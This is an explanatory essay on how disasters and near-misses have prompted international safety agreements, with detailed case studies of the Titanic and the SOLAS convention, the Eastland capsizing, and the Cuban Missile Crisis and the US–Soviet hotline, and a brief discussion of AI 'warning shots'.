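# Crises and near-misses as triggers of international safety agreements

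## What does it mean for a shock to trigger an agreement?

An international safety agreement is a commitment between governments to prevent a shared danger, or to limit the harm if prevention fails. Many of the best-known ones came soon after a disaster or a narrow escape. After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986, states adopted two binding conventions on nuclear accidents within five months. After COVID-19 began to spread worldwide in early 2020, governments took more than five years to adopt a pandemic agreement, even though the disease killed millions of people in that time. The size of the harm evidently does not alone determine how fast governments agree.

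People often say that a crisis or near-miss "triggered" a treaty. This can mean that the treaty would never have existed without the event, that it would have come later, or only that people mentioned the event in speeches about the treaty. These claims are different enough to need separate terms.

### Shocks, near-misses and warning shots

A shock is any disaster, crisis or near-miss that suddenly draws governments' attention to a danger. A near-miss is an event that could have ended in catastrophe but did little or no harm, such as a nuclear standoff that ends without a war.

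Writers on AI often discuss "warning shots", but they use the term in different senses. It usually means an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger believable. *Warning shot*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, instead requires the event to be a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of human extinction or something comparable by making people worry about the next one. The entry uses "warning sign" for anything that raises concern, even a persuasive book, though it notes that many people use the two terms interchangeably. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) lists conditions for a warning shot to work, among them that it comes early enough, that it is sudden and surprising, that people blame AI for it, and that somebody has a policy response ready. The condition about blame concerns attribution, which means establishing what caused an event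 and who was responsible.

It is best to define "warning shot" without requiring that the event changed minds. Some people use the term only for events that did, which makes "warning shots change minds" true by definition and therefore useless for predicting the effect of the next event.

Political scientists have an older term, "focusing event", which John Kingdon coined in a 1984 book on how issues reach the agenda of the US federal government. He applied it loosely to crises and disasters, symbols that catch on, and policymakers' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland narrowed it in 1997 to things that happen at a particular time and place. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes his definition of a potential focusing event: it is sudden and relatively rare, it does harm or reveals "the possibility of future harms", the harm falls or could fall on a definable area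 or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it "virtually simultaneously". A near-miss can therefore qualify, since possible harm is enough, but not if officials keep it secret.

Birkland wrote of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will get. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) calls his theory "entirely retrodictive", meaning that it explains events after the fact. His studies looked for effects over the two years after each event.

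COVID-19 fits the definition of a focusing event badly. DeLeo and his co-authors, Birkland among them, argue that it was neither sudden nor unexpected to experts, and that it had no particular location. By contrast, *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* calls the pandemic a prime example of a focusing event. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it is also substantive, because an emergency that builds over months may never give governments a single week in which they all discover the same problem.

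### From proposal to entry into force

A treaty can stall at several stages, and a shock can affect any of them. First, someone has to propose an agreement between states. Officials or lawyers then write a draft, and delegations negotiate over it, sometimes for years. The next stage is adoption, which the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* defines as the formal act that establishes the form and content of the text. Adoption normally requires the consent of all participating states, but an international conference called for the purpose can adopt a text by a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting. An international organisation usually adopts one through a resolution of its representative body.

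Adopting a treaty does not by itself bind any state, and in most large treaties, neither does signing it. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that where a treaty requires ratification, a state's signature expresses its willingness to continue the process. Until it ratifies, the state must refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies, and the interval before then gives its government time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs.

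Entry into force is the date from which the treaty binds its parties. A treaty among many states typically enters into force only after a fixed number of ratifications. Some treaties also require certain kinds of state to be among the ratifiers, and some add a delay after the required number is reached. Even then, the treaty binds only the states that have consented. This process can take years. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies these rules, dates from 1969 and entered into force in January 1980. Some routes are quicker. Two governments can agree to be bound by signature alone on routine matters, and a treaty may allow states to apply it provisionally before it enters into force.

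Any claim about how quickly an agreement followed a crisis needs a specified end point. The five months for Chernobyl and the five years for COVID-19 both run from the start of the emergency to the agreement's adoption. Counting to entry into force, or to the day a particular country ratified, would give different figures.

A claim that a shock triggered an agreement also has to specify the kind of instrument. In the broad legal sense, a treaty is any written agreement between states, under international law, by which they intend to create rights and duties. "Convention", "protocol" and "agreement" are mostly titles, and according to the UN guide, titles normally have no overriding legal effect. A memorandum of understanding is less formal. It typically covers operational or technical matters and needs no ratification, so it can be concluded quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union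 used one to set up their hotline in 1963. Governments often choose the word "declaration" because they want to state aspirations without binding themselves, as they did at Rio in 1992, but the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty in the full sense. The only safe course is to work out what the parties meant to be bound by, which can be difficult, according to the UN guide.

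The distinction matters after a shock because a declaration is the easiest thing for leaders to produce while the public is still paying attention, and people can easily mistake it for a stronger commitment.

### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon used three more or less independent streams to explain why attention so rarely turns into policy, drawing on interviews with more than 240 people involved in US federal policy, mainly in health and transport. The problem stream contains the conditions that officials might decide to treat as problems. Officials notice a condition when a statistic worsens, an existing programme is visibly failing, or a focusing event occurs. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals. The politics stream contains elections, interest groups and what politicians take to be the national mood.

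Change becomes possible when, at the same time, people recognise a problem, a workable proposal exists and those in power are willing to act. Kingdon called this short period a policy window. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress in *Multiple streams analysis* that many windows open, but most close before anyone uses them.

This happens because attention shifts within days, while a serious proposal takes years to develop. Specialists have to circulate and amend it until it looks technically feasible, affordable and acceptable to the people who would have to vote for it, a process Kingdon called "softening". An expert who starts work on the day of the disaster will usually finish after everyone has moved on. The people who get their way therefore tend to have prepared earlier. Kingdon describes them as advocates who "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand".

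Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers already know that a solution exists. A ready text (a draft agreement, or part of one, written before the event that makes governments willing to adopt it) saves time once the window opens and, if they are right, may also help to keep it open.

The multiple streams model was developed to explain policymaking in Washington, but researchers have since applied it widely. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a review that found 311 meaningful applications between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis discuss attempts to extend the model to international organisations, especially the European Union. Treaties are still harder to fit into the model, because the same shock has to open a policy window in many countries at once,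 each with its own elections and lobbies. A single unmoved government can be enough to prevent an agreement if its participation is essential.

Mucciaroni, in *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, makes the more basic criticism that the model as a whole is not falsifiable. (The "garbage can" is an earlier theory of muddled decisions in organisations, from which Kingdon borrowed.) If a proposal succeeded, an analyst can always say that the politics must have been favourable, since otherwise it would have failed. Mucciaroni also thinks the streams are less separate than Kingdon claimed: a worsening problem can bring down a government, and experts often write proposals with a particular problem in mind. He finds that the model explains when an agenda changes better than it explains why.

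The last of these criticisms applies directly to shocks. A disaster may fully explain why states signed an agreement in a given year but explain almost nothing about what they signed or why they were willing to sign it at all. Researchers can partly answer the charge of unfalsifiability by looking for each ingredient separately from the outcome, for example by checking whether a dated draft existed before the event.

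### Four things a shock can do

Suppose a disaster happens and a treaty follows. At least four histories fit that description.

- The shock created a new idea. Nobody had proposed the measure before, and the event showed people a gap that they had not seen. Birkland's later work gives some reason to expect this to be uncommon: he argues that focusing events can help to break a deadlock or accelerate an existing trend, but that they "do not by themselves create new politics and policies".
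- The shock revived an old proposal. Somebody had written the text, and governments had rejected or shelved it or simply failed to agree on it. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 is a domestic example. According to DeLeo and colleagues, it overcame a lengthy deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.
- The shock sped up a negotiation already under way. Delegations would probably have finished anyway, but later, or with a weaker text.
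- The shock only supplied a public justification. Governments had already decided to act for other reasons, and the event gave them a way to explain it.

A shock can trigger different parts of the same treaty in different ways. One article may copy a ten-year-old draft, while the next addresses a failure that nobody had considered before the accident.

What participants said at the time is weak evidence of whether an event inspired a proposal or merely came at a good moment for it. Birkland describes how advocates present an event as proof of policy failure, and often claim that it would have done less harm, or would never have happened, if their proposal had been adopted sooner. They would say this in either case. Dated documents are better evidence, and three questions about them make a workable test.

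A treaty can be compared with the texts that existed the day before the shock, including formal drafts, failed resolutions, technical guidelines and proposals that were never considered. If the treaty closely follows one of these, its content did not come from the shock.

Finding out what a shock changed requires comparing the agreement's clauses with earlier drafts, because a signature alone is not enough evidence. DeLeo and colleagues warn that new legislation after a disaster does not prove learning, since many such laws just send more money to existing institutions and programmes. Suppose a draft asked states to report accidents "where practicable", and the treaty adopted after an accident requires them to report "immediately". The shock plausibly explains the change to "immediately", and that word might matter more than the rest of the document. A new duty to run an incident channel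 (a standing line by which one government warns another of a serious accident or malfunction) would be a bigger change, if no earlier draft had contained it. Changes of position also count, such as a government dropping an objection it had held for years.

Around the time of the shock, a new leader may also have taken office, a rival may have become friendlier, or an industry may have found a cheap substitute for the dangerous product. Any of these changes could have produced the agreement on its own, or could have enabled the shock to produce it.

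The test cannot show what would have happened without the shock, but it can narrow the possibilities for a single case. It works poorly where archives are closed or where people shared the important ideas in conversation. It is most informative when a text had existed unchanged for a long time, nothing else important changed, and governments adopted it within months of the event. The shock then very likely explains the timing, even though it contributed nothing to the wording.

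### Why the famous cases mislead

People remember the shocks that led to treaties. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, write that international governance regimes have rarely emerged from foresight alone, and they point to Chernobyl and to the financial crisis of 2007–08. They may be right. But examples of agreements that followed crises cannot establish it. One would also have to count the agreements that came without a disaster, such as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. (To their credit, they do include COVID-19 as a cautionary tale, and they say plainly that crises have not reliably produced good governance.)

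The share of agreements that follow a shock can be very different from the share of shocks that are followed by an agreement. If, to use invented numbers, a century has 200 serious shocks and 12 safety agreements, and 10 of those agreements each follow a different shock, then 83% of agreements follow a shock but only 5% of shocks are followed by an agreement. Both figures are correct, but the first could lead someone to conclude that agreements need disasters, and the second that disasters hardly ever produce agreements. Someone asking whether the next disaster will lead to a treaty needs the second figure, and studying the famous cases gives only the first.

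Even the 5% would not show that shocks cause agreements. To show that, it would have to be higher than the rate at which agreements appear in quiet periods. In a field where something goes badly wrong every few years, almost any treaty will follow a recent disaster, even if only by coincidence.

To learn whether shocks trigger agreements, researchers need to collect failures as deliberately as successes. *The politics of international regime formation* (Young 1989) asks why states manage to build institutions for some cross-border problems and not for others that seem similar. Birkland's *After Disaster* does something comparable for domestic policy, using successes and failures that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. For international agreements, near-misses are the hardest failures to collect, because a government that has narrowly avoided a catastrophe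 often has good reasons to keep quiet about it. An unknown number of near-misses are therefore never recorded.

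## How did the loss of the Titanic lead to a convention on safety at sea?

The British liner *Titanic* struck an iceberg off Newfoundland late on 14 April 1912 and sank in under three hours. More than 1,500 people died. Twenty-one months later, on 20 January 1914, thirteen states signed the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), with Australia, Canada and New Zealand signing in their own right. Its successor now covers about 99% of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. The case is useful for comparing a treaty with earlier proposals, because the British inquiry into the sinking published many of them with their dates.

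### The rules before April 1912

British law set lifeboat requirements by the size of the ship, not by the number of people aboard. In 1894 the Board of Trade, the government department in charge of shipping, issued a table that required more boats for bigger ships up to 10,000 tons. Every ship above that size needed the same minimum of 16 boats, with a total capacity of 5,500 cubic feet. The largest emigrant steamer afloat at the time measured 12,952 tons, compared with 46,328 for the *Titanic*.

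The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry calculated the legal lifeboat requirement in *Board of Trade's Administration*, a chapter of its 1912 report. As an emigrant ship, the *Titanic* had to add three-quarters to its basic required capacity with extra boats or rafts, for a total of 9,625 cubic feet. At 10 cubic feet per person, that meant places for 962 people. The ship had places for 1,178, more than the law required, but it was carrying 2,201 people and could lawfully have carried 3,547.

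Sir Alfred Chalmers, who had advised the Board on nautical matters until 1911, defended the old table. He said that the Atlantic passenger trade had an excellent safety record, that ships were getting stronger, and that a crew could not quickly launch more than about 16 boats. He added that extra boats would need extra men with nothing else to do on the voyage, and that owners were already carrying more boats than the law required. Lord Mersey, the judge who led the inquiry, saw "much force" in these arguments but did not think they justified leaving the table unchanged for 18 years.

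The idea of providing lifeboat places for everyone predated the Titanic. In 1886 three Board of Trade officials recommended doubling the number of boats that Atlantic emigrant ships had to carry, and persuading owners to add enough collapsible boats and rafts for everybody else aboard. In 1887 a House of Commons committee went further, saying the law should require all seagoing passenger ships to provide for the safety of everyone on board, at least in moderate weather.

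The Board had also begun to revise its table in February 1911, after questions in Parliament. Its principal ship surveyor drew up a scale that would have given a ship of the *Titanic*'s size enough lifeboat places for all 2,201 people, though he would have allowed a large reduction for ships with good watertight compartments. An advisory committee's *Report of Life-Saving Appliances Subcommittee* then proposed a rule that would have let a ship like the *Titanic*, with efficient compartments and a radio, sail with 830 places, 348 fewer than it had. The Board replied on 16 April 1912, the day after the sinking, and asked for a more thorough revision. Mersey was satisfied that officials had ordered the letter some days earlier. The Board wanted more than the committee had offered, but without the disaster the new rule might easily have made no difference to the biggest liners.

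*All Stations—Distress* (Hersey, 2012) explains that the first international radio convention, concluded in Berlin in 1906, generally required coast stations, but not ships, to operate around the clock. Most liners had only one operator, who had to sleep. The steamer *Californian* was a few miles from the *Titanic*, but its operator had gone off watch before the first distress call at 12:15 a.m. Another ship, the *Carpathia*, heard the call ten minutes later but arrived after the *Titanic* had sunk. It rescued about 700 people from the lifeboats.

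Governments had tried to agree on common rules before, at an international marine conference that the United States hosted in Washington in 1889, but its proposals made slow progress. According to Khan (2017), in *The International Ice Patrol*, Britain was the main obstacle because it preferred to write its own rules and invite other countries to accept them. In 1892 the minister responsible told Parliament that British law already covered many of the Washington recommendations, and that he was still corresponding with foreign governments about others, including the code of signals and the load line (Hansard, 1892). Khan calls the decades before 1914 futile, which is a little harsh, since states meeting in Brussels in 1910 had agreed conventions on collisions and salvage. But no treaty set rules for how passenger ships were built or how many lifeboats they carried.

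### Two inquiries and two conferences

A US Senate subcommittee began questioning witnesses on 19 April 1912, four days after the sinking, and reported on 28 May. The British inquiry opened on 2 May and reported on 30 July. Both reports recommended lifeboat places for everyone aboard and a radio operator on duty day and night, although the British report would have allowed exceptions to the lifeboat rule where it was impracticable.

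The United States Senate Inquiry's *Recommendations* also called for at least four skilled crew members for each lifeboat, and for bulkheads (the upright walls that divide a hull into compartments) spaced so that a ship could survive the flooding of any two neighbouring compartments. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Recommendations* would no longer have let owners carry fewer lifeboats if their ships had good compartments, and would have required ships to slow down or change course in the dark when ice was near. The last of its 24 recommendations was to call an international conference.

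The United States had bargaining power. It accepted other countries' safety certificates if their inspection laws resembled its own, and the Senate committee wanted to end this unless those countries soon tightened their laws. A British or German line would then have had to satisfy every American regulation before it could take passengers from New York, which gave even a country used to writing its own rules a good commercial reason to prefer common ones.

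Shipowners acted before the convention. J. Bruce Ismay, the head of the company that owned the *Titanic*, told the Senate committee that his ships would no longer leave port without a lifeboat place for everyone aboard. Khan writes that within weeks every major North Atlantic line was advertising lifeboats for all.

The first international result came from a radio conference in London, which governments had scheduled before the disaster to revise the Berlin rules. It met from 4 June to 5 July 1912, and 45 countries took part, according to ITU's *International Radiotelegraph Conference (London, 1912)*. The delegates agreed that certain ships must keep a continuous radio watch and that other ships with radio must listen for the first ten minutes of every hour. Ships' radios also had to be able to run for six hours without the main generator. The conference had no power to make ships carry radio,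 so it asked governments to require it. The new rules took effect in July 1913. The meeting already had a date and a text to amend when the Titanic sank, and delegates signed a binding agreement within three months.

The general conference on safety took longer to arrange. Accounts differ on whose idea it was. The Spectator (1914) congratulated the German Emperor, while a speaker reported in Marine Review (1915) said the call had come from the United States. The conference opened in London on 12 November 1913, and Mersey presided. The head of the Board of Trade told the delegates that they owed the conference to the *Titanic*.

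A host would say something like that in any case, but the dates support him. Governments had discussed common safety rules since at least 1889 without producing a treaty, and then agreed on one in ten weeks. The disaster was probably not the only cause. Khan argues that the rise of other sea powers, especially the United States, had already made Britain's policy of acting alone untenable. This would help explain why Britain was willing to host the conference, but Britain had been in that position for years, so it does not explain why the conference met in 1913.

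### What the convention required

The basic lifeboat rule, in article 40, was that a ship must never carry more people than its lifeboats and approved rafts could hold. The lifeboats had to hold only three-quarters of the maximum number aboard, and rafts could take the rest, so the common summary "lifeboats for all" is inaccurate. Even so, The Spectator noted that the convention as a whole went further than two British committees had recommended since the disaster. On lifeboats, the disaster revived a proposal that was more than 25 years old.

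The radio rules partly addressed the problem of the *Californian*. Ships carrying 200 or more people at 13 knots or faster had to keep a continuous watch, and so did any transatlantic ship with more than fifty people aboard. Smaller passenger ships on routes closer to land needed a continuous watch for only seven hours a day, with a partial watch afterwards. The *Californian* was a cargo steamer with no passengers that night, so the transatlantic rule would have applied only if its crew had exceeded fifty.

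The bulkhead rules were the most technical part. Some of the *Titanic*'s bulkheads had not reached high enough, so as the bow sank, water could spill over the top of one into the next compartment. Marine Review's *Safety at Sea* (1914) describes how the convention tackled this:

- For each point along the hull, designers had to calculate the "floodable length". This was the longest section, centred on that point, that could fill with water without submerging a line three inches below the deck where the bulkheads ended.
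- They had to assume that water would fill 95% of the volume of passenger spaces but only 60% of cargo spaces, where the cargo itself takes up room.
- The floodable length then determined how long a compartment could be, with the highest standard of safety for the longest ships that mainly carried passengers.

Ships over 699 feet long also needed a double bottom that extended partway up the sides for at least half their length. But these rules applied in full only to ships whose construction began after 1 July 1915. For older ships, governments only had to consider improvements that were "practicable and reasonable".

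The ice patrol was a new idea. Soon after the sinking, the US Navy sent two cruisers to look for icebergs near the Grand Banks of Newfoundland and warn passing ships. In 1913, Britain and its steamship companies paid for a ship to do similar work. The convention put the United States in charge of a permanent patrol and divided the cost, with Britain paying 30% and France, Germany and the United States 15% each. According to Khan, shipping companies liked the patrol because, unlike a more southerly route, it cost them nothing.

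Governments were much less willing to tell ships where to go. An American naval officer, Matthew Maury, had proposed separate Atlantic lanes for each direction in 1855, and five steamship companies had voluntarily adopted agreed tracks in 1898. Britain put three options to the conference, including one under which governments would order ships to follow fixed routes. The delegates chose the weakest, under which companies would go on selecting their own routes but would have to publish them. Even after the deaths of 1,500 people, governments held to the long-standing principles that the seas were free and that a ship's master chose the course. Khan attributes the delegates' choice to these principles.

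Some of the convention's rules, such as those on basic fire safety, had little to do with the *Titanic*. Another liner, the *Volturno*, had burned in the Atlantic a month before the conference opened.

### War, and the second attempt

The convention was due to take effect in July 1915. By the deadline for ratification, 31 December 1914, much of Europe was at war and only Britain, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden had ratified. In a note attached to its ratification, reproduced in The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)*, Britain reserved the right to postpone enforcing some provisions until the fighting ended. The Lyttelton Times' *Safety at Sea* (1914) reported that the US Senate consented that December but insisted on the right to set higher standards for American and foreign ships. The British treaty record shows an American signature but no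 ratification.

Sources disagree about whether the convention ever entered into force. UK Parliament's *Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* gives 1 July 1915 as the date, but this record needs some caution because it also lists a Romanian ratification in 1905, nine years before the convention existed. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency that now oversees the treaty, states in *History of life-saving appliances requirements* that the war prevented it from entering into force. According to Khan, the convention's wording should have bound the five ratifying states to one another, but it seems that nobody treated it as binding, which could explain the disagreement. There was also a practical obstacle, since the states that had joined were responsible for only 39% of the cost of the ice patrol.

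The patrol went ahead anyway in 1915 and 1916. It stopped for two seasons after the United States entered the war and resumed in 1919. Khan reports no loss of life or property to icebergs in the patrolled area since the service began, although ships have had minor collisions there. Between 1882 and 1890, ice had sunk at least 14 commercial and passenger vessels and seriously damaged 40 more. The patrol was not the only reason for the improvement, because shipping companies also moved their routes south and ships later acquired radar.

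National governments put much of the rest of the convention into their own rules. Khan lists Britain, France, the United States and the Scandinavian countries, and he believes that shipowners followed most of the convention voluntarily. His evidence supports this well for lifeboats and the ice patrol, but he does not show that builders followed the bulkhead rules during the war.

In 1927 Britain reported to the other signatories what it had done on these subjects since 1914, and a new conference met in London from 16 April to 31 May 1929. Eighteen countries signed the resulting convention (Hoover, 1929, *Message to the Senate Transmitting a Convention for the Promotion of Safety*). It kept the old fire rules and the requirement of a lifeboat place for everyone on board. But the delegates had learned from later wrecks that having enough boats was not sufficient. When a ship leaned heavily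 to one side, boats stored away from the davits (the cranes that lower them) had obstructed people trying to launch the others (Marine Review, 1929).

This convention entered into force in 1933. Governments had agreed on a text less than two years after the *Titanic* sank, but took more than twenty years to bring a widely ratified version into force. They replaced it in 1948, 1960 and 1974. The 1974 version is still in use and is much quicker to amend than its predecessors.

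### Did extra lifeboats help to capsize the Eastland?

On 24 July 1915 the excursion steamer *Eastland* rolled onto its side while tied to a wharf in the Chicago River, killing 844 people. It was about to take factory workers and their families to a picnic across Lake Michigan. The transport historian George Hilton argued in *Eastland: Legacy of the Titanic* (1995) that the push for lifeboats after 1912 had contributed to the disaster.

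The timing supports him. Three weeks earlier, the owners had added three lifeboats and six rafts to the upper decks, where extra weight makes a ship less stable. The ship was now carrying its first full load since that change. A manager of another Great Lakes line had warned Congress that some of the region's shallow ships would turn over if the law required them to carry so many boats.

The new boats and rafts also allowed the owners to raise the ship's licensed capacity from 2,183 people to 2,500. If the additional 317 people weighed 140 pounds each, they added about 22 tons, and many passengers stood on the upper decks. The higher capacity may therefore have mattered as much as the weight of the boats.

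On the other hand, the *Eastland* had been unstable for years. It had leaned alarmingly with a large crowd aboard in 1904, long before anyone added the lifeboats. The crew kept it upright by filling and emptying water tanks low in the hull, which left a lot of room for error. In 1935 a federal appeals court accepted that the ship had been seaworthy and blamed an engineer for mishandling the tanks. Both explanations can be true. The lifeboats probably reduced a safety margin that was already very thin, and without them the same mistake with the tanks might have caused only another scare.

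The convention caused none of this. It covered voyages from one country to another, and the *Eastland* was going from Illinois to Indiana. The United States also had not ratified it. The relevant law was the American Seamen's Act of March 1915, which would not apply to American ships until November. The owners chose to add the boats early, though they could have limited the ship to fewer passengers instead.

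The American law nevertheless suited the *Titanic* much better than a top-heavy lake steamer like the *Eastland*. The *Titanic* had sunk slowly in a calm sea, which gave its crew time to launch 18 of its 20 boats. The *Eastland* capsized beside the dock within minutes, before anyone could launch a boat. The Spectator had warned in January 1914 that boats were only one part of safety at sea and could be dangerous. The 1929 convention required a stability test for every new passenger ship.

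## What did the Cuban Missile Crisis contribute to the hotline and the test ban?

The Cuban Missile Crisis, unlike the loss of the *Titanic*, was a near-miss. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade. The two countries came close to nuclear war before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In June 1963 their governments signed a memorandum setting up an emergency communications link, the "hotline". In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

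There is a much stronger case that the crisis led to the hotline than that it led to the test ban. The hotline directly addressed a problem that had arisen in October 1962. Nuclear testing had not caused the crisis, governments had been negotiating a test ban since the 1950s, and by the summer of 1963 they had several other reasons to conclude one.

### Slow messages in October 1962

At the height of the crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he saw some understanding of the situation in the president's latest letter (*Khrushchev to Kennedy*, 1962). A messenger brought this reply to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. on 26 October. The embassy had to translate it and cable it to Washington, and the White House received it at 9:15 p.m. Washington time, about eleven and a half hours after delivery. Time magazine reported in 1963 that some exchanges had taken as long as seven hours,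 evidently an underestimate.

By 28 October the leaders had found that they could communicate faster by broadcasting their messages. Khrushchev sent his over the radio, and Kennedy answered it before the official text had reached him (Kennedy, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*). The White House also released his answer to the public. Broadcasting saved hours, but it meant that each leader was bargaining in front of his own citizens and allies.

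Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* describes how Kennedy and his advisers at one point had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow wanted. A direct line would have let them ask, though the answer might still have been unclear. The US State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis* says the two leaders struggled to understand each other's intentions despite a flurry of messages, and "perhaps because of it".

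A hotline between the two capitals also could not have prevented some of the dangers. *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force*, published by the German political foundation KAS, recounts how American ships attacked the Soviet submarine B-59 with depth charges while it was out of contact. Its captain assumed that war had begun and prepared to fire a nuclear torpedo, but Vasily Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, refused his consent. A hotline could not have reached the captain, but if he had fired, it might have helped Khrushchev persuade Kennedy that he had not ordered the attack.

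### A proposal that both sides had already made

The idea of a direct line predated the crisis by several years. The Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and experts from both sides discussed the subject at Geneva in 1958 without reaching a conclusion. Miller writes that a direct link was proposed, unsuccessfully, as early as 1958. 27east's *High-Stakes Hotline* names the Harvard strategist Thomas Schelling as a private advocate, along with the magazine editor Jess Gorkin, who pressed the idea on the presidential candidates in 1960.

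The proposal then entered official texts, dated in *Hot Line Agreements*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists. In September 1961 Kennedy presented a disarmament programme to the United Nations that called for a commission to study ways of reducing the risk of war, including war through "failure of communication". The American outline of a disarmament treaty, dated 18 April 1962, went further and proposed "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government and with the UN Secretary-General. The Soviet draft of March 1962 had contained nothing similar, but on 16 July the Soviet Union amended it to include better communications between the same people.

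Three months before the crisis, both governments had already put the idea of a hotline in writing. Neither had acted on it, because each had made it part of a plan for general and complete disarmament, which meant abolishing most of the world's armed forces. The Soviet Union would not separate the communications measures from the rest of its programme. Since no agreement on general disarmament was in sight, there was no prospect of a hotline either.

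Before the crisis, Kennedy did not seem to be in a hurry to set up a hotline. On 23 July 1962, a reporter asked him whether he was making progress towards a direct telephone line to Khrushchev for emergencies. He replied that he had not done that, and that communications were not the problem: "We understand each other, but we differ" (Kennedy, 1962, *The President's News Conference*). He also warned about governments getting out of touch with each other, but he thought regular meetings with ambassadors would prevent this.

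On 12 December, less than seven weeks after the crisis ended, the United States gave the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a negotiating body in Geneva, a working paper on reducing the risk of war from "Accident, Miscalculation, or Failure of Communication". The phrase "Failure of Communication" came from the 1961 programme. The important change was that governments could now adopt the paper's measures separately or as a group, so the hotline no longer depended on a package that nobody expected to pass.

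The Soviet Union accepted the proposal on 5 April 1963. The chief American and Soviet delegates began private talks four days later, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Cool To U.K. "Hot Line" Interest*, and signed the memorandum on 20 June. It needed no ratification and took effect the same day. The line began operating on 30 August, ten months after the crisis.

The body of the memorandum, reproduced in the Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding*, is only three short paragraphs long. The governments agreed to set up the link "as soon as technically feasible", to keep it working, and to deliver messages promptly to their heads of government. They did not include the UN Secretary-General, whom both of their 1962 drafts had mentioned. A technical annex contained most of the detail:

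- Messages would travel by a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup.
- Each side would write in its own language, so the two governments exchanged teleprinters, four sets each, with a year's supply of spare parts.
- The United States would supply encoding machines for the Moscow end, and the Soviet Union would pay for them.

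The hotline carried only written messages, though the State Department's historians, like many people, call it a telephone link. According to *Time*, Kennedy preferred written messages because he feared that a few heated words over a telephone might lead to war.

The crisis very probably explains why the two governments agreed on a hotline in 1963. They had already written down the idea before the crisis, but the crisis exposed the exact failure that the proposal addressed. Within weeks, the United States offered to treat the hotline separately, and the Soviet Union then dropped its insistence on a package. No other event in those months explains both changes nearly as well.

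### The hotline in the war of 1967

Nobody sent a substantive message over the hotline for almost four years. On 5 June 1967 war broke out between Israel, backed by the United States, and Arab states backed by the Soviet Union. At 7:59 that morning, Washington time, a message arrived from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, urging President Lyndon Johnson to use his influence on Israel. The two leaders had exchanged 20 messages by the end of the war on 10 June, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the conflict.

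On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American naval ship, the USS *Liberty*, by mistake. The United States sent aircraft towards it from a carrier in the Mediterranean, and Johnson's staff worried that the Soviet Union would think the planes were joining the war. According to documents reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, Johnson's message explaining that the aircraft were only going to investigate left Washington at 11:17 a.m. and reached Moscow at 11:24. By 12:30 Johnson had Kosygin's reply that he had passed the information to the Egyptian president. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, said that avoiding this sort of misinterpretation was one reason for having the hotline.

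However, an American official had already telephoned the Soviet embassy in Washington with the same explanation at 10:15, an hour before Johnson's message went out. Ordinary diplomacy was therefore quicker at first, but the hotline made certain that the news would reach Kosygin himself without waiting for the embassy to report it.

Two days later, as Israeli troops advanced in Syria, Kosygin used the line to warn that if the fighting did not stop within hours, the Soviet Union might take action that could lead to "a clash, which will lead to a grave catastrophe". Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, later summarised the message as "if you want war, you will get war". Johnson responded by ordering the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Transmission times in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* indicate that the leaders exchanged six messages in just over three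 hours that morning. In one, Kosygin complained that Johnson's information about an Israeli ceasefire in Syria was wrong.

Miller concludes that the hotline made the crisis worse at this moment. That may be a little too harsh, since Kosygin could have delivered the same threat through an ambassador. But a fast line gives a leader less time to reconsider an angry message and the recipient less time to think about the reply. On the other hand, Johnson could answer 34 minutes after receiving the threat, while a similar warning in 1962 might have taken half a day to reach the president. The danger passed partly because Israel had taken the territory it wanted and was ready to stop.

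Later leaders also used the hotline to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that he sent a message over it during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 to "keep up the pressure" on Moscow. Jimmy Carter said he used it for the toughest message of his presidency, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Nevertheless, both governments kept the line and repeatedly modernised it. In 1971 they also agreed to use it outside crisis negotiations, to warn each other about events such as missile launches that the other side might misunderstand.

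### Fallout and inspections

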